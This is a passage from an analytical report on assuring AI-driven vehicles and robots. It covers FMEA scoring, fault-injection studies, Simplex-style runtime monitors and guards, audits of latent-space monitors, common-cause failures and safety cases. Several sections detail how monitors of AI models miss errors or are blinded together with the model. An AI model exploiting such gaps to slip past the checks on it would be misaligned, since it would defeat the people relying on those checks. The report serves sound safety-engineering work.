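| U-Net, quantised weights | Overlooks the edge of the road in unusual light | 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 | Quantisation-aware training | 50 |
| Trajectory planner | Plans an impossible manoeuvre, such as a 90-degree turn at highway speed | 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 | Check the path against physics | 50 |
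| Text conditioning | Misreads a command, or acts wrongly where traffic drives on the left | 10 × 5 × 2 = 100 | Verify that the path matches the command | 50 |
| Training dataset, corrupted | Makes the same error in many situations | 10 × 4 × 2 = 80 | Check labels and sensor calibration | 40 |

### Testing the scores

Pitale and colleagues state that the scores are expert judgement and that the analysis is partial. Even as judgement, the improvements are hard to accept, because all eight come from lowering the detection score to 1 while severity and occurrence stay the same. Each new RPN is therefore severity times occurrence, and would be the same for any measure assumed to work almost perfectly.

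The published row for quantisation-aware training lowers the detection score when it should lower occurrence. This training simulates the rounding so that the model learns to cope with it, which makes the failure rarer but doesn't help anyone notice it. *fNIRS in global child health research* (2026), an FMEA of a brain-imaging project, defines detection in the usual way, as the chance that a problem goes unnoticed when it occurs. By that definition, the training should lower occurrence, perhaps from 5 to 2, and leave detection at 3. The RPN would be 60 instead of 50. The difference is small, but an engineer could conclude from the published row that the car will notice a missed road edge, when it still needs something to do so.

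The check for corrupted data is easier to defend. *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign of the intraoperative frozen-section specimen pathway* (2026) counts a failure as detected if someone can identify it before it reaches the next step. Finding a wrong label before training would meet that definition.

The order of the rows is also odd, because all four failures with the maximum severity are in the bottom half, below four failures with a severity of 9. A 90-degree turn at highway speed has an RPN of 150 and a phantom pedestrian has 252, so a team with time for only three rows would leave the turn for later. The order stays the same after the improvements.

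The mitigated table also has no rows for the monitor, the evaluator or the arbitrator. A monitor can reject a good path, and all three take computing time, which Pitale and colleagues acknowledge could delay the car's reaction. Any added component can fail, so it should have its own rows.

Engineers can replace some of these judgements with measurements by injecting a failure and watching what the vehicle does. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) reports 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights. In 9,661 runs, the researchers left the perception software unchanged but altered the information it passed to the controller by removing vehicles, adding phantom ones, hiding part of the view, shifting positions or delaying the data. The other 8,695 runs had only the ordinary sensor errors, and the car crashed in roughly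 1% of them.

| Injected failure | Odds of a collision compared with the ordinary runs |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 times |
| Blind region | 4.92 times |
| Positions rotated by a camera angle error | 2.52 times |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 times |
| Information 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.81 times |
| Distances wrong by a random factor | 1.46 times (not statistically significant) |

HySAFE-AI ranks phantoms highest, but in this experiment missing a real vehicle was considerably more dangerous than detecting one that wasn't there. The HySAFE-AI table has no general row for a missed vehicle or pedestrian, and no row for a path that arrives late. The experiment probably understates the danger of phantoms, though, because all five other vehicles were on the cross street and none could hit the car from behind when it braked for a phantom. Nascimento and colleagues also used a deliberately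 simple controller and a single junction. The severity of a failure depends on the traffic around the car, which can't be shown by a single score from 1 to 10.

Where a fault occurs also matters. *FaultGene* (2026) describes tests in which engineers flipped bits in the perception, planning and control software of a modular driving system. Faults in the later stages spoiled more drives than faults in perception. The tests covered computing faults rather than learned mistakes, and did not include an end-to-end model. Still, they show that engineers can measure how a failure spreads instead of relying on a panel's judgement.

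### Multiplying ranks

An RPN would be questionable even with better scores. The scores are ordinal, so they show which of two failures is worse but not by how much. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, yet multiplying the scores assumes that it is. Lowering detection from 2 to 1 halves the RPN, while lowering it from 10 to 9 reduces it by only a tenth, even though the second change might save more lives. The thousand possible combinations of scores also produce only 120 different RPNs, so very different failures often have the same RPN.

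In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026), nine physicists from cancer centres in Ontario scored 63 ways radiotherapy could go wrong. Treating a patient with the wrong version of a plan and a collision between two parts of the machine both had a risk priority number (RPN) of 72. The wrong-plan error had a severity of 9 and could be catastrophic for the patient.

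The car industry has moved away from the RPN towards action priorities, which the American and German industry associations AIAG and VDA introduced in 2019. Rangel and colleagues compared the two methods. To assign a high, medium or low priority, the team doing the analysis looks up the three scores in a table that gives severity the most weight and detection the least. The team must act on a high priority and should act on a medium one, while a low one needs only continued monitoring. With action priorities, a maker would gain less by lowering detection scores alone.

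Action priorities still depend on guesses about how often failures occur. With scores that emphasised severity, the older method, which also selects every failure with a severity of 8 or more, flagged 30 failures. The new method flagged seven of these, and 16 of the 23 it left out had a severity of 8 or more. Rangel and colleagues see the shorter list as an advantage, and physicists with long experience of their machines may well know which failures are rare. The makers of a new driving model lack that experience, so a low occurrence score is a poor reason for them to set aside a fatal failure.

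### Do analysts give the same scores?

Most studies of agreement come from hospitals, where FMEA is common. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (2021), which covers lung radiotherapy at a British centre, individual scores for 17 of 34 failures differed by more than 5 points on at least one scale. Rangel and colleagues found that their physicists disagreed most about detection, even after discussion. *Real-time gated proton therapy* (2025) reports that agreement on occurrence and detection fell in treatment planning and plan checking, possibly because each physicist had met different problems at work.

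*Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy* (2022) reported a more encouraging result. Only 5% of the RPNs differed significantly between a group that had full training in FMEA and one that had a short version, though this doesn't mean that the people in each group agreed with each other. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* (2026), two physicists scored the failures separately and the team settled on a consensus, but it didn't record how far apart the scores had been. The team then examined failures with an RPN of at least 100, a threshold it chose partly to keep the number of failures manageable.

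Small disagreements about scores matter in the HySAFE-AI table. If another expert gave the top row a detection score of 5 instead of 4, its RPN would rise by 63, to 315. That rise is larger than the 36-point gap between the top row and the row for the out-of-date dataset.

Analysts seem to agree much better when they classify failures that have already happened. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *Why Attention Fails* (2025), two researchers classified reported faults in attention-based networks, the kind used in most language models. Their kappa was 0.91 for the faulty component, 0.85 for the symptom and 0.93 for the root cause. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), two experts used a fixed list of ways in which groups of medical AI agents fail, and their kappa averaged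 0.76 over 330 cases. Classifying past failures is easier than predicting new ones, so these figures do not measure whether a list is complete. But they suggest that different people can use a catalogue of AI failures consistently, which the hospital studies do not show for the scores.

### Khlaaf's objection

Khlaaf would object to the scores even if every analyst agreed on them, because they treat systematic failures like random hardware failures. Machine learning makes the problem worse, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. She also points out that FMEA concentrates on defects in parts, so it misses failures that emerge only from the whole system.

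Her point about random failures undermines the occurrence score, but it can be partly answered. A systematic failure happens whenever its circumstances recur, and those circumstances occur with some frequency. If a model detects phantom objects in wet snow, the manufacturer can measure how many it detects per 1,000 kilometres on a given set of routes in winter. That rate depends on the model, the routes and the season, so it can change when the car moves to another town. The HySAFE-AI table gives an occurrence score of 7 without specifying a distance, route or season, so nobody could confirm or refute it.

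Emergent failures are hard to find by analysing one block at a time. For example, a planner might slow down on white roads and so hide the perception block's weakness in snow. An analyst who examines each block separately would have no reason to record this. A fault tree can show combinations, but only those its author thinks of. *UniSTPA* (2025) extends STPA to the layers inside an end-to-end model in an attempt to address this problem.

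Khlaaf still accepts FMEA for examining components within a wider analysis of the system, and the qualitative version fits that role. Pan and colleagues propose an FMEA for AI that records how a system can fail, what causes each failure, which signals reveal it and which controls limit it. They look for failures at four levels: technical components, the working loop around them, the conduct of AI agents, and the network and its governance. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it. No component seems to have failed on its own, so the table could catch this failure only if it covered the connections and the people as well as the blocks of the model.

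Pitale and colleagues themselves cite an earlier qualitative FMEA of a visual navigation system, so the dispute is mostly about the scores.

### How complete is a catalogue?

The value of a qualitative FMEA depends on which failures it finds. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012) tested two hospital teams' analyses of the use of two antibiotics. The teams left out missed doses, the most common failures in the hospital's incident reports, and their severity and probability scores did not correlate significantly with those reports.

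The closest test on an AI product used software that plans radiotherapy automatically. Two earlier expert analyses had listed 68 and 290 possible failures. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026), a team of medical physicists, software developers and quality assurance engineers asked language models for more. The models produced 190 suggestions. The team discarded 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, leaving 79 that neither expert analysis had contained.

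The experts scored three of the 79 failures above the threshold for high risk. In the worst, staff skip a quality check because they assume the software has done it. In another, people assume that a colleague is responsible, and in the third, nobody has the task of checking the outlines of organs and tumours. All three occur outside the model, but each could let a model's mistake reach a patient.

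The language models were much less useful for scoring. Their average RPN was 110, compared with 36 for the experts, mainly because they rated the failures as more severe and harder to detect. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of such tools, also lists inconsistent scoring as a weakness.

A catalogue of 290 failures can still miss important ones, so its length is poor evidence that it is complete. A better test is for the maker to freeze the catalogue and run new drives chosen to resemble real use. If none of 3,000 such drives produces an unlisted failure, the maker can be 95% confident that the chance of one is below about 1 in 1,000 per drive.

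Developers usually want to look at results as they arrive and stop testing when the results are good enough, which would invalidate that simple calculation. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with a method based on a classic question in ecology, the chance that the next animal seen belongs to a new species. After each test, the method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next run shows a new kind of failure, and this limit stays valid no matter when the developer stops. The developer needs a rule for deciding whether a failure is new, and test inputs that match real use or differ from it in a known way.

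Li and colleagues tested the method on records of coding agents and on artificial data, not on vehicles. The method also gives every new failure the same weight, so a maker could meet the limit and still have missed a rare, fatal failure, for which a chance of 1 in 1,000 per drive would be far too high. Still, no panel can judge what the limit measures just by reading the list.

### A catalogue without a total score

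A standard could justifiably require a catalogue of failure modes and an analysis of how each failure spreads. For every block and interface in the architecture file, the maker would go through a published list of AI failure modes and either describe how each one could appear or explain why it can't. The results would go in a table, with each row giving the cause, the path to the product's output and the hazardous event in the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) that could follow. Prevention and detection would have separate columns, so that a preventive measure such as quantisation-aware training could not be counted as a monitor.

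An assessor can test such a row. For the phantom obstacle, she could have the maker insert one into the features that the planner reads, then see whether the car brakes and whether the monitor flags it. If nothing happens, either the path in the table is wrong or the effect depends on a situation that the row should state. This test requires access to the interface, but no agreement on whether to score detection 3 or 4.

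For the most severe events, the maker would also draw a fault tree and list every failure that could cause the event on its own. At each AND gate, it would name anything that could make both input events happen together, such as fog. Probabilities would be optional, but the maker would have to say how it measured any it included.

The standard shouldn't set an acceptable RPN. One optimistic detection score can move a failure below any threshold, and the physicists in Ontario disagreed most about detection. Makers could still use scores or action priorities internally to decide what to work on first. If the standard needs its own ranking, it could rank failures by their severity in the HARA, and then by the number of independent safeguards between the failure and the harm.

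The most likely objection is that makers will copy the published list into a table without thinking. The assessor's tests would discourage this, since the effect predicted in a copied row will often be wrong. Another objection is that a list written for diffusion models will soon be out of date. The list should therefore be a separate document that a committee can revise without reopening the standard. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* (2026) describes a prototype of such a resource, a shared database that combines failures from many published analyses and lets users submit new ones.

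The work also takes time. In the trial in children's hospital care, units proposed 19 analyses and completed eight, and lack of time stopped seven of the others. A maker of driving software has more resources than a hospital ward but will retrain its model far more often than a ward changes its procedures. After retraining, it could keep the catalogue and repeat the injection tests for the most severe failures, since the list of possible failures changes more slowly than the model's response to them.

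## Monitors, redundancy and independence

No catalogue of failures is complete, so a maker also needs to limit harm from failures that nobody foresaw. One established approach is to let a complicated component run the machine, but only within limits that a simpler component enforces. The maker then needs strong evidence about the simple component and can accept weaker evidence about the complicated one. In a product built on a foundation model, this approach requires a runtime monitor, which checks the model's inputs, internal state or outputs during operation and can reject an action.

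### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral thesis Sha supervised, sums it up as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes these parts:

- the machine under control, which engineers call the plant;
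- a complex controller that nobody has verified;
- a verified safety controller, which acts as the backup;
- a monitor that watches for the machine approaching a safety limit;
- a switch that hands control to the safety controller.

The monitor only has to check that the safety controller could still bring the machine to a safe state after a command, not whether the command is correct. As an example with invented figures, suppose a depot van travels at 25 mph (11.2 metres per second) and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 12.5 metres to stop, plus 4.5 metres if the monitor and brakes take 0.4 seconds to react. The monitor can therefore allow any command from the model while the nearest obstacle is more than 17 metres away, but must brake at 17 metres whatever the model commands.

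A backup can also keep a system running instead of stopping it. The Boeing 777's flight controls pair a sophisticated new controller with a simpler one, based on the older 747's, that can keep the aircraft flying.

### What the guard can see

The van's monitor is useful only if it has the correct positions of the obstacles. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, treat this as the central difficulty of guarding AI. They consider it infeasible at present to understand a trained network well enough to show that it is almost free of faults. They therefore want to trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler components, which they call guards.

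Some guards need no AI. For example, a conventional navigation system can detect when a drone is about to leave its permitted airspace and turn it back. A guard in a car can also use simple physics to check whether a planned path would hit anyone, but it usually gets people's positions from a perception network. If that network misses a pedestrian, the guard can approve a path that would hit them.

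The guard could have its own simple sensing, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this covers only some hazards. A US study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and the American Automobile Association found in tests that current emergency braking systems did nothing against sideways collisions at intersections. A guard with better perception could respond earlier and more gently, but it would need AI, so the maker would again have to trust a neural network.

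Perception Simplex, which *Synergistic Simplex* describes and extends, uses a simple, conventional geometric program to search lidar data for obstacles. Its designers worked out that the program is certain to find an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 metres, the program finds anything at least half a metre tall within 20 metres. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a half-second delay can stop within that distance from at most about 43 km/h, so this is its highest safe speed for such obstacles.

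The guarantee covers whether an object is present, but not what it is. The guard can only respond by stopping completely, and it has no information about lanes, so it may brake for a car parked safely in the next lane.

### Passing the network's outputs to the guard

Lane information from the driving network would prevent many of these stops. Safety engineers normally don't let a guard use such outputs, because a fault in the network could then disable the guard too. *Synergistic Simplex* sets out when the guard can use them without losing its guarantee. The method represents the software as a graph, with an arrow wherever a fault in one function could spread to another. Whether the guard can use an output depends on where that output lies in the graph relative to the obstacle detector the guard backs up.

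| Position of the output | Example | May the guard use it? |
|---|---|---|
| No path to or from the obstacle detector | Lane detection | Yes |
| Feeds the obstacle detector | Preprocessing of sensor data | No, because one fault could defeat both detector and guard |
| Depends on the obstacle detector | The planned path | Left open, because it creates a loop that the analysis does not cover |

The proof shows that if the obstacle detector fails while lane detection works, the car is as safe as under Perception Simplex. It does not cover the case where both fail. For example, if the network misses a stalled lorry and also misplaces the lane boundary, the guard's lidar detects the lorry, but the guard wrongly locates it in the next lane and only eases off the accelerator.

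Suppose a lane fault causes an accident in 10% of cases, a missed obstacle causes one in 90%, and a lane fault misleads the guard in 50%. With these invented figures, the formulas in *Synergistic Simplex* imply that when both detectors fail, an accident follows 91% of the time without a guard, 10% with Perception Simplex and about 50% with the new design. The paper describes the added risk as marginal, but that is true only if lane faults rarely mislead the guard or the two detectors rarely fail together.

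Functions that count as independent may well fail together in an end-to-end model. The rule treats two functions as independent if neither feeds the other, even if both read the same encoder or camera. A fault in that shared source could spoil both outputs at once. A maker who wants to use this rule therefore needs the architecture file, and the rule should also exclude outputs that share a source with the detector.

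The researchers tested the design in a driving simulator with an end-to-end model called TransFuser++. They recorded its actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, as though the model had missed it. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unguarded model hit it in all ten runs, while both guarded versions stopped every time. When it was in the next lane, no version hit it, but Perception Simplex finished only one run in ten because it kept braking to a halt, while the version with lane information finished seven.

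In the full design, the guard also reports to the model which limit its plan would break and requests another plan before taking over. TransFuser++ can't accept such instructions, so the researchers tested this part on a different planner, which finished 29 of 39 runs. The tests suggest that the design reduces unnecessary stops. However, they assumed faultless sensors, stationary obstacles and correct lane detection, and the guarantee doesn't cover hazards such as a child running into the road.

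### The fused design

Pitale and colleagues propose a different arrangement to deal with the failures in their FMEA, which keeps the end-to-end model and adds the monitor, safety evaluator and arbitrator from their fault tree. Their "policy monitor" looks for inputs unlike the training data, measures the model's uncertainty and checks that successive predictions agree. A learned verifier within it compares the path with the command.

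The design lacks two things that Simplex relies on: a monitor that engineers can verify, and a verified safety controller to take over when every path fails the checks. Part of the design's monitor is a trained network, which cannot be verified the way engineers verify a braking rule.

Pitale and colleagues work for NVIDIA, which sells a driving platform of similar design. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief (2025) shows an end-to-end foundation model beside a conventional modular system, with "safety guardrails" that pass on either the model's validated plan or a fallback plan. The paper leaves out this fallback. NVIDIA says its DRIVE AV software pairs a safety-certified perception and planning system with one that runs Alpamayo. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that chief executive Jensen Huang also lists a "policy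 and safety evaluator" among the software's parts.

The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses this software, and NVIDIA says that the second system provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. The CLA's driver still has to supervise the car, which adds a fallback that a robotaxi would not have. The products show that companies consider the design practical, but they don't show how well it works. The paper reports no test of the fused design, and the brief gives no figure for how often both systems fail together.

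### How well can a monitor recognise a bad plan?

Pitale and colleagues assumed near-perfect detection scores, which can be compared with measurements from other models. Many researchers build monitors that read a network's latent representation, on the theory that it may show problems that don't appear in the output. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether this access helps. They used the end-to-end planner VAD and LaneSegNet, which maps lanes from camera images.

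They measured each monitor by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the monitor gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen scene in which the model failed than to a randomly chosen scene in which it did not. A monitor that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The AUROC measures only how well a monitor ranks scenes, not what share of failures it would catch in use, which depends on the alarm threshold the maker sets.

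| Information the monitor reads | VAD: path more than 2 m off on average | LaneSegNet: lanes more than 0.5 m off on average |
|---|---|---|
| Internal features | 0.868 | 0.780 |
| Outputs, and for VAD also the car's state and driving command | 0.924 | 0.825 |
| Both | 0.917 | 0.811 |

For VAD, the better monitor used only 24 numbers, including the car's motion and the six points of the planned path, while the internal representation had 512. Adding the internal representation to the monitor's inputs produced no statistically significant gain for either system. For LaneSegNet, the plausible change in AUROC ranged from a loss of 0.035 to a gain of 0.008.

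The VAD comparison could be unfair because the path error depends on the path that the second monitor reads. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated it with failures that depend on information hidden from that monitor. The second monitor still did better on paths that touch the edge of the road, with 0.818 against 0.780. On paths that pass within a metre of another road user, which is the failure that matters most, the results were weak and the two monitors were practically equal at 0.703 and 0.705. Neither monitor is likely to help much if VAD has missed a pedestrian altogether, because both the internal features and the path may then look like those of an empty road.

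Some of the high scores also overstate how well the monitors work. A monitor given only the driving command scored 0.795 on errors in the car's final heading, because such errors are more common in turns. Within sharp turns, all the monitors performed close to chance. A maker who reports one average could therefore hide that a monitor fails when driving is difficult.

The audit also casts doubt on the policy monitor's search for unfamiliar inputs. For VAD, the unfamiliarity of the image features predicted failure, defined as a large path error or a new collision, no better than chance (AUROC 0.500). It worked better for LaneSegNet, with AUROCs from 0.636 to 0.729.

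On that same definition of failure, the best VAD monitor had an AUROC of 0.900. When it rejected the riskiest fifth of the scenes, the failure rate fell from 31.4% across all scenes to 17.1% among the rest. These figures imply that it missed about 43% of the failures. Most of these failures were disagreements with a human driver's path rather than accidents, so the miss rate for dangerous plans could be higher or lower.

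VAD dates from 2023 and LaneSegNet from 2024, and neither is a foundation model. A vision-language-action model could hold information that doesn't show in its path, for example that it recognises an ambulance and plans to drive on. Advani and colleagues used fairly simple monitors and recorded drives, so no warning changed what a car did. Their results show that a high score from internal features is poor evidence that a monitor needs them, but not that internal access is useless for larger models. The same comparison would work on a foundation model.

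A monitor that reads only outputs can come from a different company, and it may keep working after an update that changes the meaning of every latent number. An assessor would still need access to the model's interfaces for a separate purpose, to inject faults.

### When one cause defeats both

A monitor can perform well in tests and still fail together with the model, as in the earlier example of phantoms in fog. With the same starting figures, the model makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of them. If the two fail independently, one error goes undetected per 100,000 hours. But some errors may come from a sensor fault that also stops the monitor from detecting them, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If 20% of the errors arise this way, they alone go undetected at a rate of 20 per 100,000 hours, about twenty times the total for independent failures.

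| Situation (invented figures) | Undetected errors per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Model and monitor fail independently | 0.10 |
| 20% of errors come from a fault that blinds the monitor | 2.08 |
| The same, but the monitor misses only 0.1% of the other errors | 2.01 |
| The same as the second row, but a separate sensor keeps the monitor working in half of the shared faults | 1.09 |

Making the monitor ten times better at catching errors unrelated to the shared fault barely changes the rate, while adding a separate sensor that helps only half the time nearly halves it. The table also shows how a maker could underestimate how often the monitor misses errors. If engineers inject errors only while the sensors are healthy, they will measure a miss rate of 1%, but the rate on the road is 20.8% because the monitor misses every error that comes with the shared fault.

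Sensors are only one possible shared cause of failure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, warns that a shared failure of sensing, model or timing can defeat both the check that permits an action and the fallback. It therefore calls for testing the safeguards together as well as separately. Two networks from different companies could also share a weakness if both were trained on a public dataset with the same gap, such as too few people in wheelchairs.

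Using different kinds of sensors doesn't help much if one faulty component processes all their data. Bloomfield and Rushby recount how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and it first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But it classified her in turn as a vehicle, something else, a bicycle and an unknown object, so the tracking software never correctly predicted her path.

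### Diversity and defence in depth

Making the model and its guard as different as possible is the obvious remedy, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable. But they reject multiplying the failure rates to conclude that if each fails once in 10,000 demands, both fail together once in 100 million. That calculation assumes the failures are independent, and they know of no feasible way to validate independence strongly enough to support it. Some situations are hard for every system, so the failures coincide. In their example, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged the victim for several yards. Probably no one's test set contained such a case.

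One proposal is to give diversity a more modest role, as nuclear power stations do. A control system runs the reactor efficiently. If the reactor drifts out of a safe range, a limitation system corrects it and keeps the plant running. If that fails, a separate shutdown system stops the reactor. Only the shutdown system has to guarantee safety. The limitation system is still useful because it makes expensive shutdowns rare.

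In a car, an AI driving system would be backed up by a second, different AI system dedicated to safety, and then by a conventional emergency brake. If the driving system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the emergency brake, which cannot identify the object, would stop the car abruptly at the last moment. The second AI system also detects an unknown obstacle, but does so earlier and can change lanes.

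Bloomfield and Rushby compare several such designs by asking whether an engineer could justify strong confidence in the whole:

| Design | Strong confidence possible? |
|---|---|
| AI alone | No |
| AI with a guard that relies on the AI's own picture of its surroundings | No |
| Two different AI perception systems that contribute to one picture, with a guard on actions | Only weak confidence |
| Any of these with a conventional backup that has its own simple sensing | Yes, for the hazards that the backup covers |

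The published fused design belongs in one of the first three rows, depending on where its safety evaluator gets its information. NVIDIA's product could belong in the last row, but only if the second system perceives the road without a trained network. A "classical" driving system may still use a trained network to find pedestrians.

Bloomfield and Rushby's case is convincing wherever developers can build a conventional backup. The backup is a small component to verify, and its guarantee holds even if the two AI systems fail together. It helps less in products where it covers few of the hazards, and the table cannot show how many it covers. Bloomfield and Rushby expect that such products will also need work to make the AI more reliable.

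### Hard cases for any guard

A monitor can only enforce rules that someone has written. A hospital robot that delivers the wrong drug while keeping a safe distance from everyone breaks no rule about movement. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the same problem in a motorway simulator. Conventional safety monitors did not detect injected faults in high-level commands, because each command was safe for the car even if it made the trip impossible to complete. A monitor that predicted the consequences of each command did better. This approach works if the task can be stated in advance, and the hospital robot could similarly scan the drug's label. But an insulin dose can be within the permitted range and still be wrong for a particular patient that day. A cap on the dose limits the harm but does not detect the error, so the manufacturer should count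 such errors as undetected.

False alarms can make a monitor useless. A monitor that checks ten paths a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly rejects one path in 10,000, it interrupts the car three to four times an hour, or less often if the errors cluster. The model in the earlier example errs once per 1,000 hours, so there would be thousands of false alarms for each real one. Unnecessary braking can also cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several backup monitors, each for a narrow situation, such as radar with emergency braking in dense traffic and longer-range sensing with speed control on motorways. Another component would then have to recognise the situation correctly, and it would need strong evidence too.

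Every check also takes time, and a car at 100 km/h covers 2.8 metres in a tenth of a second. The simulated lidar in the *Synergistic Simplex* tests measured only twice a second, and a car at that speed would travel about 14 metres between measurements. The maker has to allow for all such delays when setting the distance at which the guard takes over, so a slower monitor must intervene earlier, which usually means more false alarms.

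Some machines cannot easily reach a safe state. The guillotine can stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and an insulin pump that stops for long enough harms the patient. Even a small robot can have this problem. In an example from *Physical AI*, a robot that has to break off a movement while carrying a mug can set the mug down only if it can reach a suitable surface. The Boeing 777 can switch to a simpler controller because engineers already knew how to build one that flies the aircraft. If nobody can build a simple controller for the task, the maker has to show that the model itself rarely fails, which is far harder.

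### What a standard could require

A standard could require an argument for independence without requiring proof that two components never fail together, since nobody could supply that proof. The maker would list everything that the model, the monitor and the fallback share, including sensors, computers, power, clocks, maps, training data and suppliers. For each item, the maker would state what happens to all three if that item fails, and would count the resulting errors as undetected unless a test shows otherwise. An assessor could then make one of the items fail, for example by covering the front camera, and observe how the product responds.

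A stricter rule has precedent in Canadian nuclear regulation, which requires safety systems to be completely separate from control systems, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*. Applying such a rule to every product with a foundation model would prohibit harmless uses of lane information and require two sets of sensors even in a cheap robot that can cause at most a slight bruise. A standard could reasonably require separate sensing for the most severe events in the hazard analysis and allow shared sensing elsewhere, provided that the maker analyses what happens when the control and safety systems both fail.

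The maker should also have to measure detection at the alarm threshold the product uses, on test drives that the developers did not use to tune the monitor. It should report the false alarms per hour and the share of errors caught, with that share broken down by cause and by difficult situations such as sharp turns. An AUROC alone shouldn't be enough. If the maker claims that its monitor needs the model's internal features, it should show that the monitor beats one that reads only the model's outputs and the state of the machine.

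The fallback should be documented in as much detail as the monitor. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) observes that systems built on foundation models typically lack verified fallbacks and formal conditions for switching to them. A standard could require the maker to state what the fallback does, where it works, how late it can start and what happens if every path fails the checks. The assessor would make the monitor reject everything and check whether the product reaches the promised state in time. If the maker can't name a working fallback, the monitor shouldn't justify accepting weaker evidence about the model.

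## Evidence that the system is safe enough

A maker who has found the hazards, documented the model and added a monitor still has to convince others that the product is ready for use. In several industries, makers do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan give aerospace, nuclear power and cars as examples in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

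Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. The regulator set goals, and operators had to show how they met them. This approach suits a technology that changes faster than a committee can write detailed rules. But safety cases can degenerate into paperwork, a danger that a review highlighted after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006. Habli and colleagues also concede that industries adopt safety cases because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

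### A safety case for the driving example

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the emergency brake stops the car for an adult standing ahead at up to 40 km/h". The evidence might be 300 tests on a track. The argument explains why those tests support the claim, for example why the dummies and wet patches resemble what the car will meet in a city. Makers can easily omit the argument because it seems obvious to them.

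*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* separates claims that assert safety directly from claims that hold only within stated constraints.

The top claim for a driverless car is constrained under that 2026 classification, because nobody can defend the claim that the car is safe on every road and in all weather.

Here is a sketch for a hypothetical robotaxi. An end-to-end model drives the car, and a conventional emergency brake with its own radar can stop it. All the figures are invented.

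| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A. The robotaxi is acceptably safe in one mapped district, at up to 50 km/h and without falling snow | Claims B, C and D |
| B. The analysts found the serious hazards | Hazard analyses by two separate teams |
| C. The car stops safely when it leaves the stated conditions | Track tests with artificial snow |
| D. The car drives into a person at most once in a million hours | Claims E, F and G |
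| E. The model plans a path into a person at most once in 1,000 hours | Test drives, data records, a check of the model version in the car |
| F. The brake misses at most one such person in 1,000 | Track tests, a proof of the braking rule |
| G. The brake is no more likely to miss when the model is wrong | Separate radar, fault injection, analysis of shared causes |

Only claim E is about the model itself, and it is modest because the brake provides the rest of the protection. A full case would add claims about other hazards, such as braking hard in front of a lorry.

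Claim B is easy to neglect because it produces no impressive test results. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) reports that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that a system met its requirements; the failures came from the requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the safety requirements did not cover a fault in a single sensor. A carmaker could likewise prove claim E completely and still have overlooked a fatal hazard.

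### UL 4600, AMLAS and BIG

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes it as a structure for scrutinising the evidence behind safety claims. The standard requires a safety case for the whole product but does not prescribe a failure rate or a design for the neural network. Claim E could therefore contain any number that the maker can defend.

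AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York that goes into the learned component. Its top claim is that the model satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. Habli and colleagues list its six stages, which a maker could apply to claim E like this:

| AMLAS stage | What the maker would argue |
|---|---|
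| Scoping | The model can contribute to the hazard by planning a path into a person |
| Requirements | Limits on missed pedestrians, by distance, light and rain, are enough to meet claim E |
| Data | The datasets are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| Learning | The training method suits the requirements |
| Verification | Tests on separate data meet the requirements |
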